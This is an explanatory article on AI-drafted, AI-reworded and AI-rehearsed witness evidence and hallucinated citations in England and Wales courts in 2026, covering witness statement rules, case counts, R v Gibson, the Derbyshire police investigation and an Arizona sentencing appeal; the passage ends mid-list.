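# AI-fabricated witness evidence in UK court proceedings in 2026

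## How witness evidence is given and where AI can alter it

In 2026, courts in England and Wales dealt with witness evidence that a chatbot had written, reworded or helped to rehearse. A police officer used Microsoft Copilot to write a victim's statement for a sentencing hearing, and the complainant in *R v FGD* (2026), a rape case that reached the Court of Appeal, used AI to prepare for cross-examination. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases that year with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026). Several of those cases concern invented case law rather than witness evidence.

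A chatbot here means generative AI software, such as ChatGPT or Copilot, that writes text in reply to a typed instruction, called a prompt. Lawyers already know that chatbots can hallucinate, which means producing a false statement, source or quotation as if it were true. The Civil Justice Council is the public body that advises on civil justice in England and Wales. Its consultation paper *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026) gives the example of citations that look real but lead to no actual source. Hallucinations are harder to catch in a witness's account, because nobody can look up what the witness saw the way a judge can look up a citation.

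According to *United Kingdom*, the Blavatnik School of Government's country guide to AI in criminal justice, the UK has three legal systems: England and Wales, Scotland, and Northern Ireland. The Bureau's count covers only England and Wales, as do the rules of evidence below.

### From memory to a signed statement

Evidence of fact starts with a witness's memory. A police officer or solicitor interviews the witness, or the witness writes a first draft, and the result is a witness statement, a signed written account of the facts the witness can speak to. Part 32 of the Civil Procedure Rules defines the statement by what its signer "would be allowed to give orally", so it should not include anything a judge would stop the witness from saying aloud.

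The Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 32*, which supplements those rules, requires a witness statement to be in the first person and, "if practicable", in the witness's own words. The statement must distinguish what the witness knows directly from what they believe or have heard, and give the source of the latter. It must also state the process by which it was prepared, for example face to face, by telephone or through an interpreter. The examples do not include software, but the duty to state the process arguably covers drafting by a chatbot.

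The witness then signs a statement of truth, whose prescribed wording begins "I believe that the facts stated in this witness statement are true". The witness also acknowledges that anyone who makes a false statement, or causes one to be made, without an honest belief in its truth may face proceedings for contempt of court. Because the signature confirms belief in the facts and not authorship, a witness can honestly sign a text that a solicitor, a constable or a chatbot composed, as long as they believe the facts in it.

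The signature is therefore reliable only if the witness has checked the statement carefully, and witnesses often failed to do so long before chatbots. The barrister Gordon Exall quotes a 2009 judgment in which Judge Oliver-Jones complained that witnesses often signed statements drafted in good faith by solicitors or their agents without properly considering whether they were accurate, complete or even true. The judge added that people without lawyers quite often produced better statements.

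### Civil trials, criminal trials and sentencing

At trial, a witness first gives evidence-in-chief, which is their account for the side that called them. The other side then cross-examines them. Civil and criminal courts handle evidence-in-chief very differently, which determines how much a chatbot's wording can matter.

In a civil trial, a witness's written statement stands as their evidence-in-chief under Part 32 unless the court orders otherwise, so the witness says almost none of it aloud. The law firm Hodge Jones & Allen describes the usual routine, in which the witness swears or affirms, confirms their details and signature, and then takes questions from the opposing side. The witness needs the court's permission to add to the statement, and the court gives it only for good reason. Family courts follow the same pattern under the Ministry of Justice's *Part 22*. If a chatbot chose the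 wording of a statement, the judge therefore receives that wording as the witness's evidence.

Cross-examination is the main check on a witness statement. The other side may question the witness on any part of it, including parts not mentioned during evidence-in-chief, and a witness who cannot explain a phrase or recall a detail in their own signed statement will struggle to defend it. But cross-examination does not always happen. Before trial, evidence is normally given in writing, and a party who wants to cross-examine must ask the court's permission. Even at trial, a party can sometimes submit a statement as hearsay, without calling the person who made it. The judge can give such a statement less weight, but cannot hear how the witness would have put things unaided.

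A criminal trial relies far more on spoken evidence. The witness normally gives evidence-in-chief live, answering questions from the side that called them. Their earlier police statement is mostly used to let both sides know what to expect, though a court can have it read out if neither side objects. For some witnesses, *Section 27* of the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999 allows a video-recorded interview to replace live evidence-in-chief. This is called an ABE ("Achieving Best Evidence") interview. Mondaq's *Section 28* explains that the police decide whether to record one, often with the complainant, and that the jury later watches it. The disadvantage for the prosecution is that its advocate has to accept the questions the officer asked.

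A recorded interview also has the advantage of fixing the witness's own words, often long before trial, so later conversations with a chatbot can't change them. The judges in *R v FGD* gave weight to the fact that, on the information they had, the complainant had given the interview some years before using AI. Such conversations could still alter answers given live.

A judge usually decides what the evidence is worth in a civil case, and a jury does so in the Crown Court, which tries the more serious crimes. They have to decide whether the witness is honest and, separately, whether the witness, even if honest, is right. To do this, they compare the account with the documents, the other witnesses' evidence and the answers in cross-examination. A polished statement can mislead them on both questions, because fluency and firm detail tend to look like good memory.

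A victim personal statement (VPS) is a victim's account of how a crime affected them. A judge, rather than a jury, may consider it at sentencing, after a guilty plea or a conviction. *Sentence tripled for former police officer* (2025), a government notice about an officer convicted of misconduct in public office, includes an example from a girl he had texted, who said she no longer trusted many people and saw the police differently. Embellishment is hard to spot because a VPS is expected to describe feelings, and the harm it describes can affect the length of a sentence. The officer who used Copilot in *R v Gibson* was trying to influence the sentence in this way.

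### Who may write the words

Witnesses do not have to type their own statements. *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) describes it as perfectly proper for a police officer to write a statement from what the witness has said, and many statements carry a note that the officer took the account by telephone and read it back. Lawyers also routinely help with drafting, and may check a draft for completeness and point out relevant matters the witness has not covered.

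Under the conditions Dolan and Hill set out, the text must accurately reflect the witness's own uninfluenced evidence and keep to facts, without unauthorised opinion or advocacy. The witness must read it, or have it read to them, before signing it as true, and it must carry the required declaration of truth. These conditions apply whatever tool is used to write the statement, so an officer who adds a frightening detail by hand also breaks them.

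Witness statements were breaking the ban on advocacy well before AI. In *JD Wetherspoon plc v Harris*, decided by the Chancellor of the High Court on 1 May 2013, the pub company alleged dishonest dealings over property transactions. It applied to strike out parts of a statement by a Mr Goldberger, who had not been involved with the defendant company at the time of the transaction. Most of his statement recited events from documents he had read, commented on them, argued the case and gave opinions on the commercial property market. The Chancellor considered what Goldberger could have said in oral evidence at trial. Goldberger could not have narrated events of which he had no direct knowledge or made an advocate's submissions. He also could not have given expert evidence on market practice, because the court had already refused permission for it. The Chancellor called the statement an abuse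 in all those respects and struck out the offending parts.

The Chancellor accepted that the rules on statements "are not rigid statutes" and that a court might relax them where justice required. A witness of fact may also sometimes offer an opinion as part of explaining what happened. Even so, courts can use the ruling to judge AI-written evidence without any new law. A statement that contains argument is defective whether a person or an AI wrote it, and a chatbot asked for the most persuasive version of events is likely to produce argument.

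Commercial judges went on finding statements too long, given to submissions and rarely in the witnesses' own words, as Outer Temple Chambers (2021) recount. The result was Practice Direction 57AC, a stricter regime that covers trial witness statements signed from 6 April 2021 in the Business and Property Courts, the part of the High Court that hears commercial, company and property disputes. The text, on the website of the Ministry of Justice, starts from a view of memory as "fluid and malleable", open to alteration without the person noticing. Several of its practical demands follow from that view:

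- Lawyers should take the evidence by interview where practicable, mainly with open questions, and keep a full record.
- They should avoid leading questions, those that suggest the answer, and never use them on important contested matters.
- They should make as few drafts as practicable, because going back over a draft again and again "may corrupt rather than improve recollection".
- On important disputed facts, the witness should say how well they remember.

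In addition to the ordinary statement of truth, the witness signs a confirmation that the statement contains only their personal knowledge and recollection, in their own words, and that nobody encouraged them to include anything else. A lawyer certifies that the statement complies with the rules. A litigant in person, someone who conducts a case without a lawyer, gives the confirmation without the certificate. If a party breaks the rules, the court can strike out the statement, order a new draft or penalise the party in costs. It can also make the witness give some or all of their evidence-in-chief orally, which is the most direct remedy for a statement written in someone else's words.

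Even under this regime, a lawyer may draft the statement, but its content must come from the record of what the witness said and go no further. If there is a gap, the lawyer should ask a non-leading question and let the witness answer it, rather than offer a ready-made passage for the witness to approve, amend or reject. Chatbots produce ready-made passages of this kind. The Civil Justice Council thinks that even using AI to express better what the witness said would appear to go beyond what the practice direction permits. It sees little difficulty in using AI for transcription, but notes that outside the Business and Property Courts no general rule requires lawyers to check automatic transcripts, so an error can enter the record that everyone would later use to check the statement.

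### How a chatbot changes an account

A chatbot composes text by predicting which words are likely to follow the prompt and the words already written. Its only information about the event is what somebody typed or uploaded. If the user asks it to correct the spelling, the most likely output stays close to the input. But a request for something clearer, stronger or more moving is likely to produce text that resembles other accounts of that kind, which tend to contain details such as a time, a motive or the exact words of a threat. If the witness gave no such details, the chatbot may add them, and nothing in the text shows that they didn't come from the witness.

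Smaller changes are easier to miss. Suppose a witness says, "I think he had something in his hand, it was maybe ten o'clock," and a tidied version reads, "At 10 pm I saw that he was holding an object." The edit adds no new person or thing, but the witness now sounds sure about the object and the time, and their uncertainty was itself evidence. Editing can also weaken an account by dropping an awkward fact or softening a blunt one. The Civil Justice Council lists the ways AI might affect evidence as "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing" it. Respondents to its consultation shared this concern, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council consultation highlights concerns over use of AI*.

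AI can also influence evidence through rehearsal, without altering any document. English courts forbid witness coaching, which means training a witness on the substance of their evidence, but allow witness familiarisation, which means explaining court procedure without discussing the evidence. The leading authority is *R v Momodou and Limani* (2005), a criminal appeal that the Court of Appeal quoted at length in *R v FGD*, and Simmons & Simmons' *Court warns of witness coaching by AI* cites *Ultraframe v Fielding* for the same principles in civil cases. The law firm Dechert includes in coaching any training on the answers a witness might give in cross-examination. The judges in *Momodou* thought training was dangerous even when the trainer worked with one witness alone and knew nothing of the case, because an honest witness may unconsciously shift emphasis towards what seems to be wanted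 and a dishonest one will quickly work out how to improve the story. A chatbot can therefore explain the oath and who sits where in the courtroom, but suggesting answers about the disputed events is coaching.

AI can influence witness evidence in three distinct ways. An imaginary witness who tells the police that her neighbour shouted at her can illustrate all three.

- **Invented content** is facts in a statement or record that the witness never reported. Her statement has the neighbour raising a fist.
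- **An AI-worded account** takes its facts from the witness but its wording, emphasis or order from a chatbot. The neighbour still only shouts, but the shouting has moved to the opening line and become "a tirade".
- **AI-rehearsed testimony** is oral evidence given after practising questions and suggested answers with a chatbot. She asks one what the defence will put to her about the shouting, and studies its replies before she goes to court.

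The word "fabricated" strictly fits only invented content. An AI-worded account may be entirely true, and a witness who has rehearsed may be telling the truth, but in both cases the court has lost some of its means of checking. The line between rewording and invention is not always sharp. Whether "tirade" only renames the shouting or makes it sound longer and angrier than it was depends on what the woman first said. *AI witness coaching derails UK rape trial* (2026), in the Australian legal journal Proctor, warns lawyers that a draft tidied with a chatbot may no longer be the witness's account, and advises them to keep the first draft in case they need to show that nothing was made up during editing.

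## What the count of at least 25 cases includes

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a non-profit newsroom in London, counted the cases by searching published judgments. It shared the results with the Guardian, which reported them on 26 November 2026 under the headline *Dozens of court cases in England and Wales affected by undisclosed AI use in 2026*. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the article, the material includes AI-generated witness statements, fictitious case law and nonexistent statutes.

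The category of undisclosed use or "other problems" is wide. The 25 cases could include a litigant who did not disclose a chatbot's help but put nothing false before the court, as well as a barrister who cited a non-existent judgment, even if he believed it was real. The Guardian's article also covers a complaint about long filings rather than false ones. Brett Dixon, president of the Law Society, which represents solicitors, said that where a lawyer would file three pages, courts now receive "a rambling 60 pages from a commercial AI".

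### How the story changed abroad

The Russian technology outlet CNews reported the figure a day later in *В Великобритании идут десятки судов с выдуманными нейросетями законами и показаниями свидетелей* (2026). The headline refers to dozens of ongoing British trials with laws and witness testimony invented by neural networks, and the opening lines describe all 25 as cases in which someone used information made up by AI. The Bureau's category was broader, since it also included undeclared AI use.

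CNews adds that the authorities do not disclose information about these cases. This looks like a misreading of "undisclosed" in the Guardian's headline, where the word means that people put chatbot output before a court without saying where it came from. The courts had published the judgments, which is how the Bureau found them. CNews also garbled its one example of witness evidence, turning a police officer's request for the highest sentence into a request for the harshest statement.

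Other outlets stayed closer to the original. The Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес ("Law and Business") wrote of hidden use of AI in *Поліцейський з Англії попросив ШІ написати показання так, щоб суддя заплакав* (2026). The Czech site Novinky.cz wrote of undisclosed or incorrect use in *Soudní procesy v ohrožení?*, though under a headline about AI falsifying evidence and laws. The repetition doesn't make the figure more reliable, because all the reports trace back to one search by one organisation.

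### What was false in each case

Bot Mutiny and Закон і Бізнес pick out the same five cases from the Guardian's article. The false material was case law in three of them, the text of a legal rule in one, and witness evidence in one.

The first of the case-law disputes, between tax lawyers in the High Court, involved references to cases that do not exist. The judge called the use of "generative AI hallucinations" unacceptable. The second, also in the High Court, was between two Nigerian oil companies over $21 million (£16 million). A barrister based an argument on an entirely AI-invented ruling attributed to a senior judge, and the judge hearing the case warned against relying on AI output without verifying it.

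The third concerns the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which brings most criminal cases in England and Wales. According to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026), a senior prosecutor cited a nonexistent judgment, *R v J*, three times in the written record of a decision to continue prosecuting a boy for something he allegedly did at age 11. She said she had meant a real judgment from 15 years earlier, according to Закон і Бізнес's *Прецедент, якого не існує* (2026). Two High Court judges found her witness statement about the citation "unsatisfactory" but held that the error did not affect the outcome.

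Rose (2026) pointed out in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* that the CPS had cited fictitious cases before. In July, LawFuel's *Prosecution Lawyers to Apologise for Robot-Written Legal Submissions* (2026) had described two entirely fake cases in CPS submissions to the High Court. It is uncertain whether *R v J* belongs in the count, for two reasons. The link to AI rests on the Guardian's understanding that the citation came from an AI answer to an internet search, not on a finding by the court. The Guardian also mentions the episode as a sign that the problem had reached the CPS, so it is unclear whether the Bureau counted it among the 25.

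Judge Mullen, who sits in the specialist insolvency court, heard the case about a legal rule. The Guardian reported that a junior solicitor had taken an invented quotation from a fictitious statute, but according to the High Court's judgment in *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (2026), the rule was real and only its wording was made up. An insolvency practitioner was moving to a new firm, and the court had been asked to transfer his cases and release him from liability for them. Judge Mullen asked what power the court had to release a liquidator. The law firm Pinsent Masons replied with a quotation from rule 12.37(5) of the Insolvency Rules that appeared to give that power explicitly. The judge looked the rule up on the government's legislation website and found that it deals instead with who may apply for a transfer.

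The firm then wrote that it had intended the words as a summary, not a quotation. Judge Mullen found this impossible to accept and ordered the lawyers to explain in witness statements. The firm produced 59 pages of chat logs. The junior solicitor had asked the firm's AI tool for the exact words of the rule, and the tool had generated wording with a warning to check the official text. Neither the solicitor nor the two senior colleagues who approved the letter did so. When the solicitor later asked where the quotation came from, the tool replied that it came from the solicitor's own message. The judge concluded that the letters probably resulted from a serious lack of care rather than dishonesty, according to SCC Online's *Verify Before You File*.

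Judge Mullen had also worried that if the firm's letter was unreliable, the client's witness statement might be too, and at first ordered the client to come to court and confirm it. The firm gave evidence that no AI had been used in the documents supporting the application, and the judge described the client as blameless. In the prosecutor's case, the court criticised a witness statement, but nobody has suggested that a chatbot wrote it. A search of judgments for "witness statement" and "AI" would find both cases, although the AI errors in both were about the law.

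Of the five cases described, only *R v Gibson*, the case of the Copilot victim statement, can be shown to concern witness evidence. More of the 25 may well do so, since the Guardian refers to AI-generated witness statements in the plural and these accounts don't describe about 20 of the cases. *R v FGD*, the rape case, could be one of the undescribed cases, though neither account of the Guardian's article mentions it.

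Even a reliable count of "AI-generated witness statements" would need further sorting, because a witness statement can contain false law. Invented authorities appeared in witness statements in one of the two cases that the High Court decided together in *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey*, its 2025 warning to lawyers about AI. Such a statement breaks the rule against legal argument, but its account of the facts may be accurate. Journalists also cause confusion when they use "evidence" to mean anything a party files. City AM's *Tax judge criticises 'fabricated AI cases' cited in appeal against HMRC* reports that a former restaurateur used AI hallucinations "as evidence" in a dispute over a £51,200 tax demand, although the hallucinations were case law.

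Lawyers who follow the subject also mostly see false law. In *AI in the Courtroom* (June 2026), the law firm Kingsley Napley reviewed the previous 12 months and found that judgments raising a problem with AI typically involved written submissions from lawyers and people representing themselves.

### Matthew Lee's tracker

Matthew Lee, a barrister at Doughty Street Chambers in London, keeps a longer list. It reached 100 entries in October, as Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, announced, with this provisional breakdown by court:

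| Court or other body | Entries |
|---|---|
| Employment Tribunal | 24 |
| First-tier Tribunal (appeals against official decisions, for example on tax or immigration) | 21 |
| High Court | 17 |
| Upper Tribunal (mainly appeals from the First-tier Tribunal) | 16 |
| UK Intellectual Property Office, including appeals | 7 |
| County Court | 5 |
| Family Court | 3 |
| Sheriff Appeal Court (Scotland) | 2 |
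| Court of Appeal | 1 |
| Employment Appeal Tribunal | 1 |
| First-tier Tribunal for Scotland (tax) | 1 |
| Sheriff Court (Scotland) | 1 |
| Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal | 1 |

Lee also sorts the entries by who was responsible. He attributes 64 to litigants in person, including unrepresented companies and lawyers acting for themselves, and 18 to lawyers and law-firm teams. The remaining 18 are mixed or unclear, for instance because an adviser prepared the papers for someone who then appeared alone.

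Lee's list of 100 and the Bureau's list of 25 differ in scope, so the gap between them doesn't show that the journalists missed three-quarters of the problem. The Bureau counted several kinds of AI trouble in England and Wales over one year. Lee covers the whole UK and goes back to the first cases he knew of, but he collects false citations and similar errors, so a case like *Gibson* falls outside his subject.

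Lee also requires less proof, including suspected and disputed incidents as well as confirmed ones. He warns that an entry does not establish that anybody used AI or behaved dishonestly. Not every entry is a separate judgment. When the list stood at 76 in September, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (Lee, 2026) included one incident known only from a Guardian report, because Lee had not been able to find the judgment.

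Only 29 of Lee's 100 entries come from courts, three of them Scottish. The rest come from tribunals, the Intellectual Property Office and the disciplinary body. The Guardian writes of "court cases", and if the Bureau used "court" strictly, its search would have excluded most of Lee's entries.

A third list, the worldwide database that Charlotin describes in *AI Hallucination Cases*, generally includes a case only if a court has found, or at least implied, that a party relied on hallucinated material. An allegation from the other side is normally not enough, though Charlotin makes some exceptions. Lee's collection would be smaller under that rule, even though the litigants' conduct would be the same.

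Lee's list has grown fast. He knew of two or three UK cases in February 2025, and at least 31 by the time he wrote an update for the barristers' magazine Counsel. The list later grew from 76 to 100 entries in eight weeks. Some of that growth must reflect more people using chatbots. But readers send Lee judgments, and judges who have read about hallucinations are more likely to look for them, so the list would probably have grown even if the number of false citations had stayed the same.

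### Cases that leave no published judgment

Both lists include only cases in which somebody noticed the AI use and wrote about it publicly. The Bureau's search would miss a case in which a judge accepted a chatbot's work as a person's own. It would also miss a claim that settled before trial, as most civil claims do. For example, if a defendant's solicitors spotted an invented conversation in the claimant's statement, they might use it to negotiate a lower payment, and no court would record the reason.

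Many cases that do reach a hearing also leave little public record. County court judges often give their decisions aloud, and only a small share of those decisions appear online. One published example is *Mrs Sabrena Rodney v Gee'z Micro Bar & Pitstop* (2026), a contempt judgment from the County Court at Dudley concerning a solicitor's use of AI. Crown Court juries give no reasons for their verdicts, and magistrates' courts, which handle most criminal cases, publish almost nothing. Lee's table has no entries from either court. According to Закон і Бізнес, he told the Guardian that his list might include only a small fraction of cases because so many lower-court decisions go unpublished.

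These gaps are worse for witness evidence than for false citations. Witnesses mostly give evidence in the lower courts, whose judgments are harder to find. The higher courts spend much of their time on legal argument. *Gibson* and *FGD* both began in the Crown Court and became widely known through Court of Appeal judgments. Dolan and Hill describe how the offender in *Gibson* tried to challenge his sentence. If he had not, there would have been no appeal judgment for the Bureau to find.

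For the same reasons, the figure of 25 does not give a rate. A rate needs a total to divide by, such as the number of cases heard or the number in which someone used AI, and nobody has counted the cases involving AI use. It also needs a reasonably complete count of the affected cases, and "at least 25" is only a minimum. The Bureau's figure would fit a true number of around 50 if judges noticed and recorded half of the affected cases, or around 500 if they noticed and recorded one in twenty.

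Comparisons within the lists have the same problem. Lee cautions that his 64 entries for litigants in person do not show that these litigants make more mistakes than lawyers. That would depend on how many litigants in person there are and how often they use AI. The five cases in the Guardian's article also do not show how common false law is compared with altered evidence, because false law is much easier to catch.

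## Police use of AI to write victims' statements

In *R v Gibson*, the case of the Copilot victim statement, Jerome Gibson pleaded guilty to grievous bodily harm, threatening someone with a bladed article, and two counts of damaging property. The Crown Court sentenced him to 44 months in prison, according to Dolan and Hill, who quote from the Court of Appeal's judgment of 22 September 2026.

For a sentencing hearing, a police officer uploaded the transcript of the victim's interview to Microsoft Copilot and asked for "the most impactful victim personal statement possible". The officer wanted the statement to focus on the knife offence, also cover "the abuse as a whole", and reach the higher harm category for sentencing. The officer then quoted from the sentencing guideline and told Copilot that the goal was the highest sentence and a text that would make a judge weep. The prosecution relied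 on the resulting statement in court.

The instruction about the harm category was the most directly relevant to the sentence. Most sentencing guidelines in England and Wales sort a case by the offender's culpability and the harm done, which together give the judge a starting point and a range. For many offences the victim's fear or distress counts towards harm, and the judge learns about it largely from the victim. The guideline the officer gave Copilot contained the description that the victim's experience had to match. A judge could then find the features of a more serious case in what looked like the victim's own words.

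The request to feature "the abuse as a whole" in the VPS also risked leading the judge to punish Gibson for conduct that no court had examined, if "the abuse" went beyond the four offences. A judge should sentence an offender only for what he has admitted or what the prosecution has proved.

An interview transcript is also a poor source for a VPS. Detectives mostly ask what happened, while a VPS describes how the crime affected the victim afterwards, such as lost sleep or a fear of going out. Unless the interviewer had asked about these effects, Copilot had little relevant material, yet it had been told to make the most of it. Chatbots are especially likely to invent content under those conditions.

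It therefore matters a great deal whether the victim checked the text, but Dolan and Hill do not say whether she read or signed it. Reading it carefully would have let her remove anything untrue, though the text would still have been the officer's advocacy even if she agreed with every line.

### Why the challenge failed

Gibson asked for permission to appeal against his sentence. One of his grounds was that the prosecution had relied on a victim personal statement (VPS) that an officer had prepared with AI. Under the Criminal Appeal Act 1968, the Court of Appeal can change a sentence if it considers that the offender should be sentenced differently. Police misconduct alone is not enough, so the court had to consider whether the VPS had affected his 44-month sentence.

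The judges thought the text read very much like an exercise in rhetoric or advocacy. The sentencing judge seems to have recognised this too, and took only two facts from it, that Gibson wore a balaclava and that the victim was afraid he intended to kill her.

The victim had reported those two facts in her police interview, so Copilot had not made them up. Since the sentencing judge had used nothing else from the VPS, the Court of Appeal concluded that the improper text had not increased the sentence and rejected this ground of appeal.

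That conclusion applies to only two facts in the VPS. Copilot chose the statement's language and emphasis, so it was at least an AI-worded account. Dolan and Hill report no finding that it contained invented content, but the court did not need to decide whether the rest of the statement was true, because the sentencing judge had not relied on it.

### Can a judge set aside what a text made them feel?

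The court's reasoning depends on the sentencing judge having relied on the two facts and disregarded the effect of the prose around them. This is hard to verify because sentencing remarks record the judge's reasons, and the judge may not be aware of everything that influenced the sentence. No formula produces a sentence of 44 months, so if a moving text had added two or three months, the remarks would look the same.

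Wording also matters more for the fear of being killed than for the balaclava, because fear has degrees and the weight a judge gives it depends partly on how vividly the judge imagines it. The sentencing judge read about that fear in a text designed to cause tears. Tracing the fear back to the interview proves that the victim reported it, but not that the judge gave it the weight it would have had in the victim's own words.

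There are still good reasons to trust the judge. Judges regularly read evidence to decide whether it is admissible, and if they exclude it, they decide the case without it. They also hear emotional speeches from defence lawyers at almost every sentencing hearing. A reader who notices an attempt at manipulation can resist it, and may even overcorrect. In this case, a man in a balaclava had threatened someone with a blade, which is grave and frightening however it is described.

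An appeal court can also avoid asking what the judge felt. It can set the victim personal statement aside and decide whether 44 months is a proper sentence for the offences, using only the facts from the interview. If it is, a passing emotional reaction hardly matters. This test would be a firmer basis for the result than the sentencing judge's ability to ignore the text, although the reasoning that Dolan and Hill report rests on what the judge relied on.

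The larger weakness is that the reasoning works best against clumsy manipulation. The officer asked for something so extreme that the judge apparently saw through it. If another officer asked for a restrained statement that met each criterion for the higher harm category, the judge would have no reason to distrust it and might rely on all of it. Its facts might still be traceable, in some form, to the interview. The appeal court would then have to decide how much of the harm described came from the victim's account and how much from the statement's emphasis.

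VPSs can lower sentences as well as raise them. In 2026, Lord Justice Dingemans gave judgment in the case of Martyn Johnson, who had received a conditional discharge, meaning no immediate punishment, for two stalking offences. Counsel for the Solicitor General, a government law officer, argued that this was too lenient because the sentencing judge had relied too heavily on the VPS and on the time Johnson had already spent in custody.

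Eight days after *Gibson*, the Arizona Court of Appeals in the United States reached the opposite result in *State v. Horcasitas*. It threw out a sentence because the judge had relied on an AI-generated video of the dead victim. *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair* (Brown, 2026) summarises the ruling. The defendant had shot a man during a confrontation at a traffic light, and a jury convicted him of manslaughter. At sentencing, the victim's family played a video that mixed real recordings with a synthetic version of the victim, who expressed forgiveness in words his sister had imagined for him. The judge praised the video, called it genuine and imposed a sentence of 10.5 years.

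The victim, Christopher Pelkey, died in 2021. CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video* describes his family's use of an AI video of him speaking as probably the first in an American court. His sister stood by the video's content and told Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, that "Chris' sentiment does not change".

The Arizona judges accepted the genuine footage but found the synthetic part unreliable because it presented the sister's ideas as the victim's own statements. They held that telling the court about the AI did not cure this. The defendant had not objected at the time, so he had to show fundamental error. The judges could not determine exactly how the video had affected the sentence, but they found that the sentencing judge had relied on it and that the resulting prejudice made the hearing fundamentally unfair. It made no difference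 that the invented words were forgiving and might have been expected to help him.

Both courts asked whether the judge had relied on the AI-generated material, and their different results partly reflect different facts. The Arizona judge had openly embraced the material, whereas the judge in *Gibson* had used only facts that had another source. Pelkey had never said the words in the video, but the victim in *Gibson* had described the balaclava and her fear. The Arizona court, however, was willing to give the offender a new hearing without knowing how much the material had affected the sentence. An English court that took the same approach would have to resentence an offender whenever a judge had relied on the wording of an AI-written VPS, even if nobody could say how many months it had added.

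The officer's conduct in *Gibson* probably also disadvantaged the victim. Because the officer had turned her victim personal statement into advocacy, the judge used only two facts from it, both already in her interview. Any other true information it contained about her life since the attack carried no weight.

### The rule for police statements

The Court of Appeal called the officer's conduct "deplorable" and said the police must never produce witness statements "of any kind in this way", nor should anyone ever rely on such a statement in a criminal case. The words "of any kind" extend the rule beyond VPSs to statements police take from eyewitnesses and complainants and, on a natural reading, to officers' statements about their own observations.

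The scope of "in this way" is less clear. On a narrow reading, the court prohibited officers from telling a chatbot to produce a statement that would secure a particular outcome. Dolan and Hill lean towards this reading. They think the court objected to the officer corrupting the evidence, and that AI was merely the means. On a broader reading, the court prohibited officers from feeding an interview into a chatbot and presenting the output as the witness's statement, whatever the instructions.

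The two readings give different results when an officer asks Copilot to turn a transcript into a neutral first draft and then goes through it with the witness. The narrow reading would permit this, in line with the older practice of officers writing statements for witnesses to check. The broader reading would forbid it, which is safer for the evidence because Copilot can remove a witness's hesitations even when the prompt is neutral. But the judges were dealing with an officer who had openly asked for the highest sentence, so they did not need to consider milder cases.

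The ground of appeal failed because the VPS had not affected the sentence, so the judges did not need to lay down a rule. A later court could therefore treat the condemnation as strong guidance rather than binding precedent, but a police force or prosecutor would be reckless to ignore it. Dolan and Hill argue that the same view must apply in every other kind of court, including inquests.

The rule is also a little hard to reconcile with the result. The court said that nobody should rely on a statement prepared like this one, yet it left in place a sentence for which the judge had taken two facts from that statement. The best way to reconcile them is to treat the interview as the real source of those facts. In a future case, the prosecution could withdraw the VPS and direct the judge to the relevant lines of the transcript. The victim could also make a new statement without the officer's prompts.

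That would protect the offender but do little to deter the officer. If the judge recognises that the text is fabricated, the sentence stands, and if nobody notices, the offender gets the longer sentence the officer wanted. Any real deterrent has to come from police discipline or criminal law. Dolan and Hill report that the officer in *Gibson* no longer works on the front line and is under investigation over his conduct "in this and other cases".

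### The Derbyshire investigation

A similar allegation had become public in Derbyshire three months before the *Gibson* judgment. Rayo's *Police officer being investigated ‘for using AI to create evidential material’* cites a Financial Times report that an officer had allegedly used AI to create evidential material in a number of cases. The county's police force, Derbyshire Constabulary, confirmed that it had opened a criminal investigation into an allegation of perverting the course of justice. Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026) reported on 15 June that the force had removed the officer from frontline duties but did not name the officer or give details of the suspected misconduct.

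The more specific claims come from unnamed people familiar with the case, cited in Irish Legal News' *Police officer suspended after allegedly using AI to bias evidence*. They allege that the officer, a detective, used a chatbot to prepare victim impact statements and case summaries for prosecutors. He allegedly told it to maximise the impact of the statements and to produce material likely to support a decision to charge. One source spoke of "good-sounding words" meant to achieve outcomes the detective believed were justified. The force has not confirmed any of these details.

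Some reports do not clearly separate allegation from fact. Irish Legal News writes both that the force suspended the detective and that it removed him from frontline duties. Removal from frontline duties is the milder step, and the one the force confirmed. *Predictive policing*, by the civil liberties group Liberty, first presents it as fact that a detective prepared evidence with biased prompts, and adds "allegedly" only when it describes what the prompts were.

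#### What the alleged offence requires

Perverting the course of justice is a common-law offence, created by judges rather than Parliament, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. In December 2025, in a case that did not involve AI, a jury convicted Lauren Evans, then a police officer, of "doing acts tending or intended to pervert the course of public justice". Dingemans records in *R v Lauren Evans* that she lost her job and received 12 months in prison, and that the Attorney General asked the Court of Appeal to consider whether the sentence was too lenient.

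To convict an officer over an AI-written statement, prosecutors would need to show that the officer meant to interfere with how a court or prosecutor reached a decision. An officer who lets a chatbot tidy a statement and fails to notice an invented detail has been careless but has not committed this offence. Intention is often hard to prove, but chatbot users tend to type out what they want. The prompts in *Gibson* recorded the officer's purpose, which a statement drafted by hand would not have done.

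Believing the suspect was guilty would not obviously help an officer accused of this. The officer might say that he wanted a just result and only helped a victim to express herself. But the court decides what result is just, and it cannot do so properly if an officer has secretly shaped the evidence. It is uncertain how far that argument would succeed if the officer had only reworded the statement and every fact in it was true. Nobody had been charged in Derbyshire when these reports appeared, so no jury had considered it.

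#### What could happen to the convictions

Irish Legal News reports that some rape convictions are under review because the detective had worked on rape investigations. The Crown Prosecution Service has not disclosed how many, saying only that it is "engaging with" defence teams and courts that the officer's conduct may have affected. Police Professional reported in June that Alex Murray, the head of PoliceAI, a new national centre for AI in policing, knew of no prosecution that had collapsed as a result.

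A review is not a finding that any conviction is wrong. How much damage an AI-written document could do depends on where in the case the police or prosecutors used it:

- A victim impact statement, or VPS, normally reaches the judge only after a conviction. A biased one could lengthen a sentence, as Gibson argued, but it couldn't have led the jury to convict.
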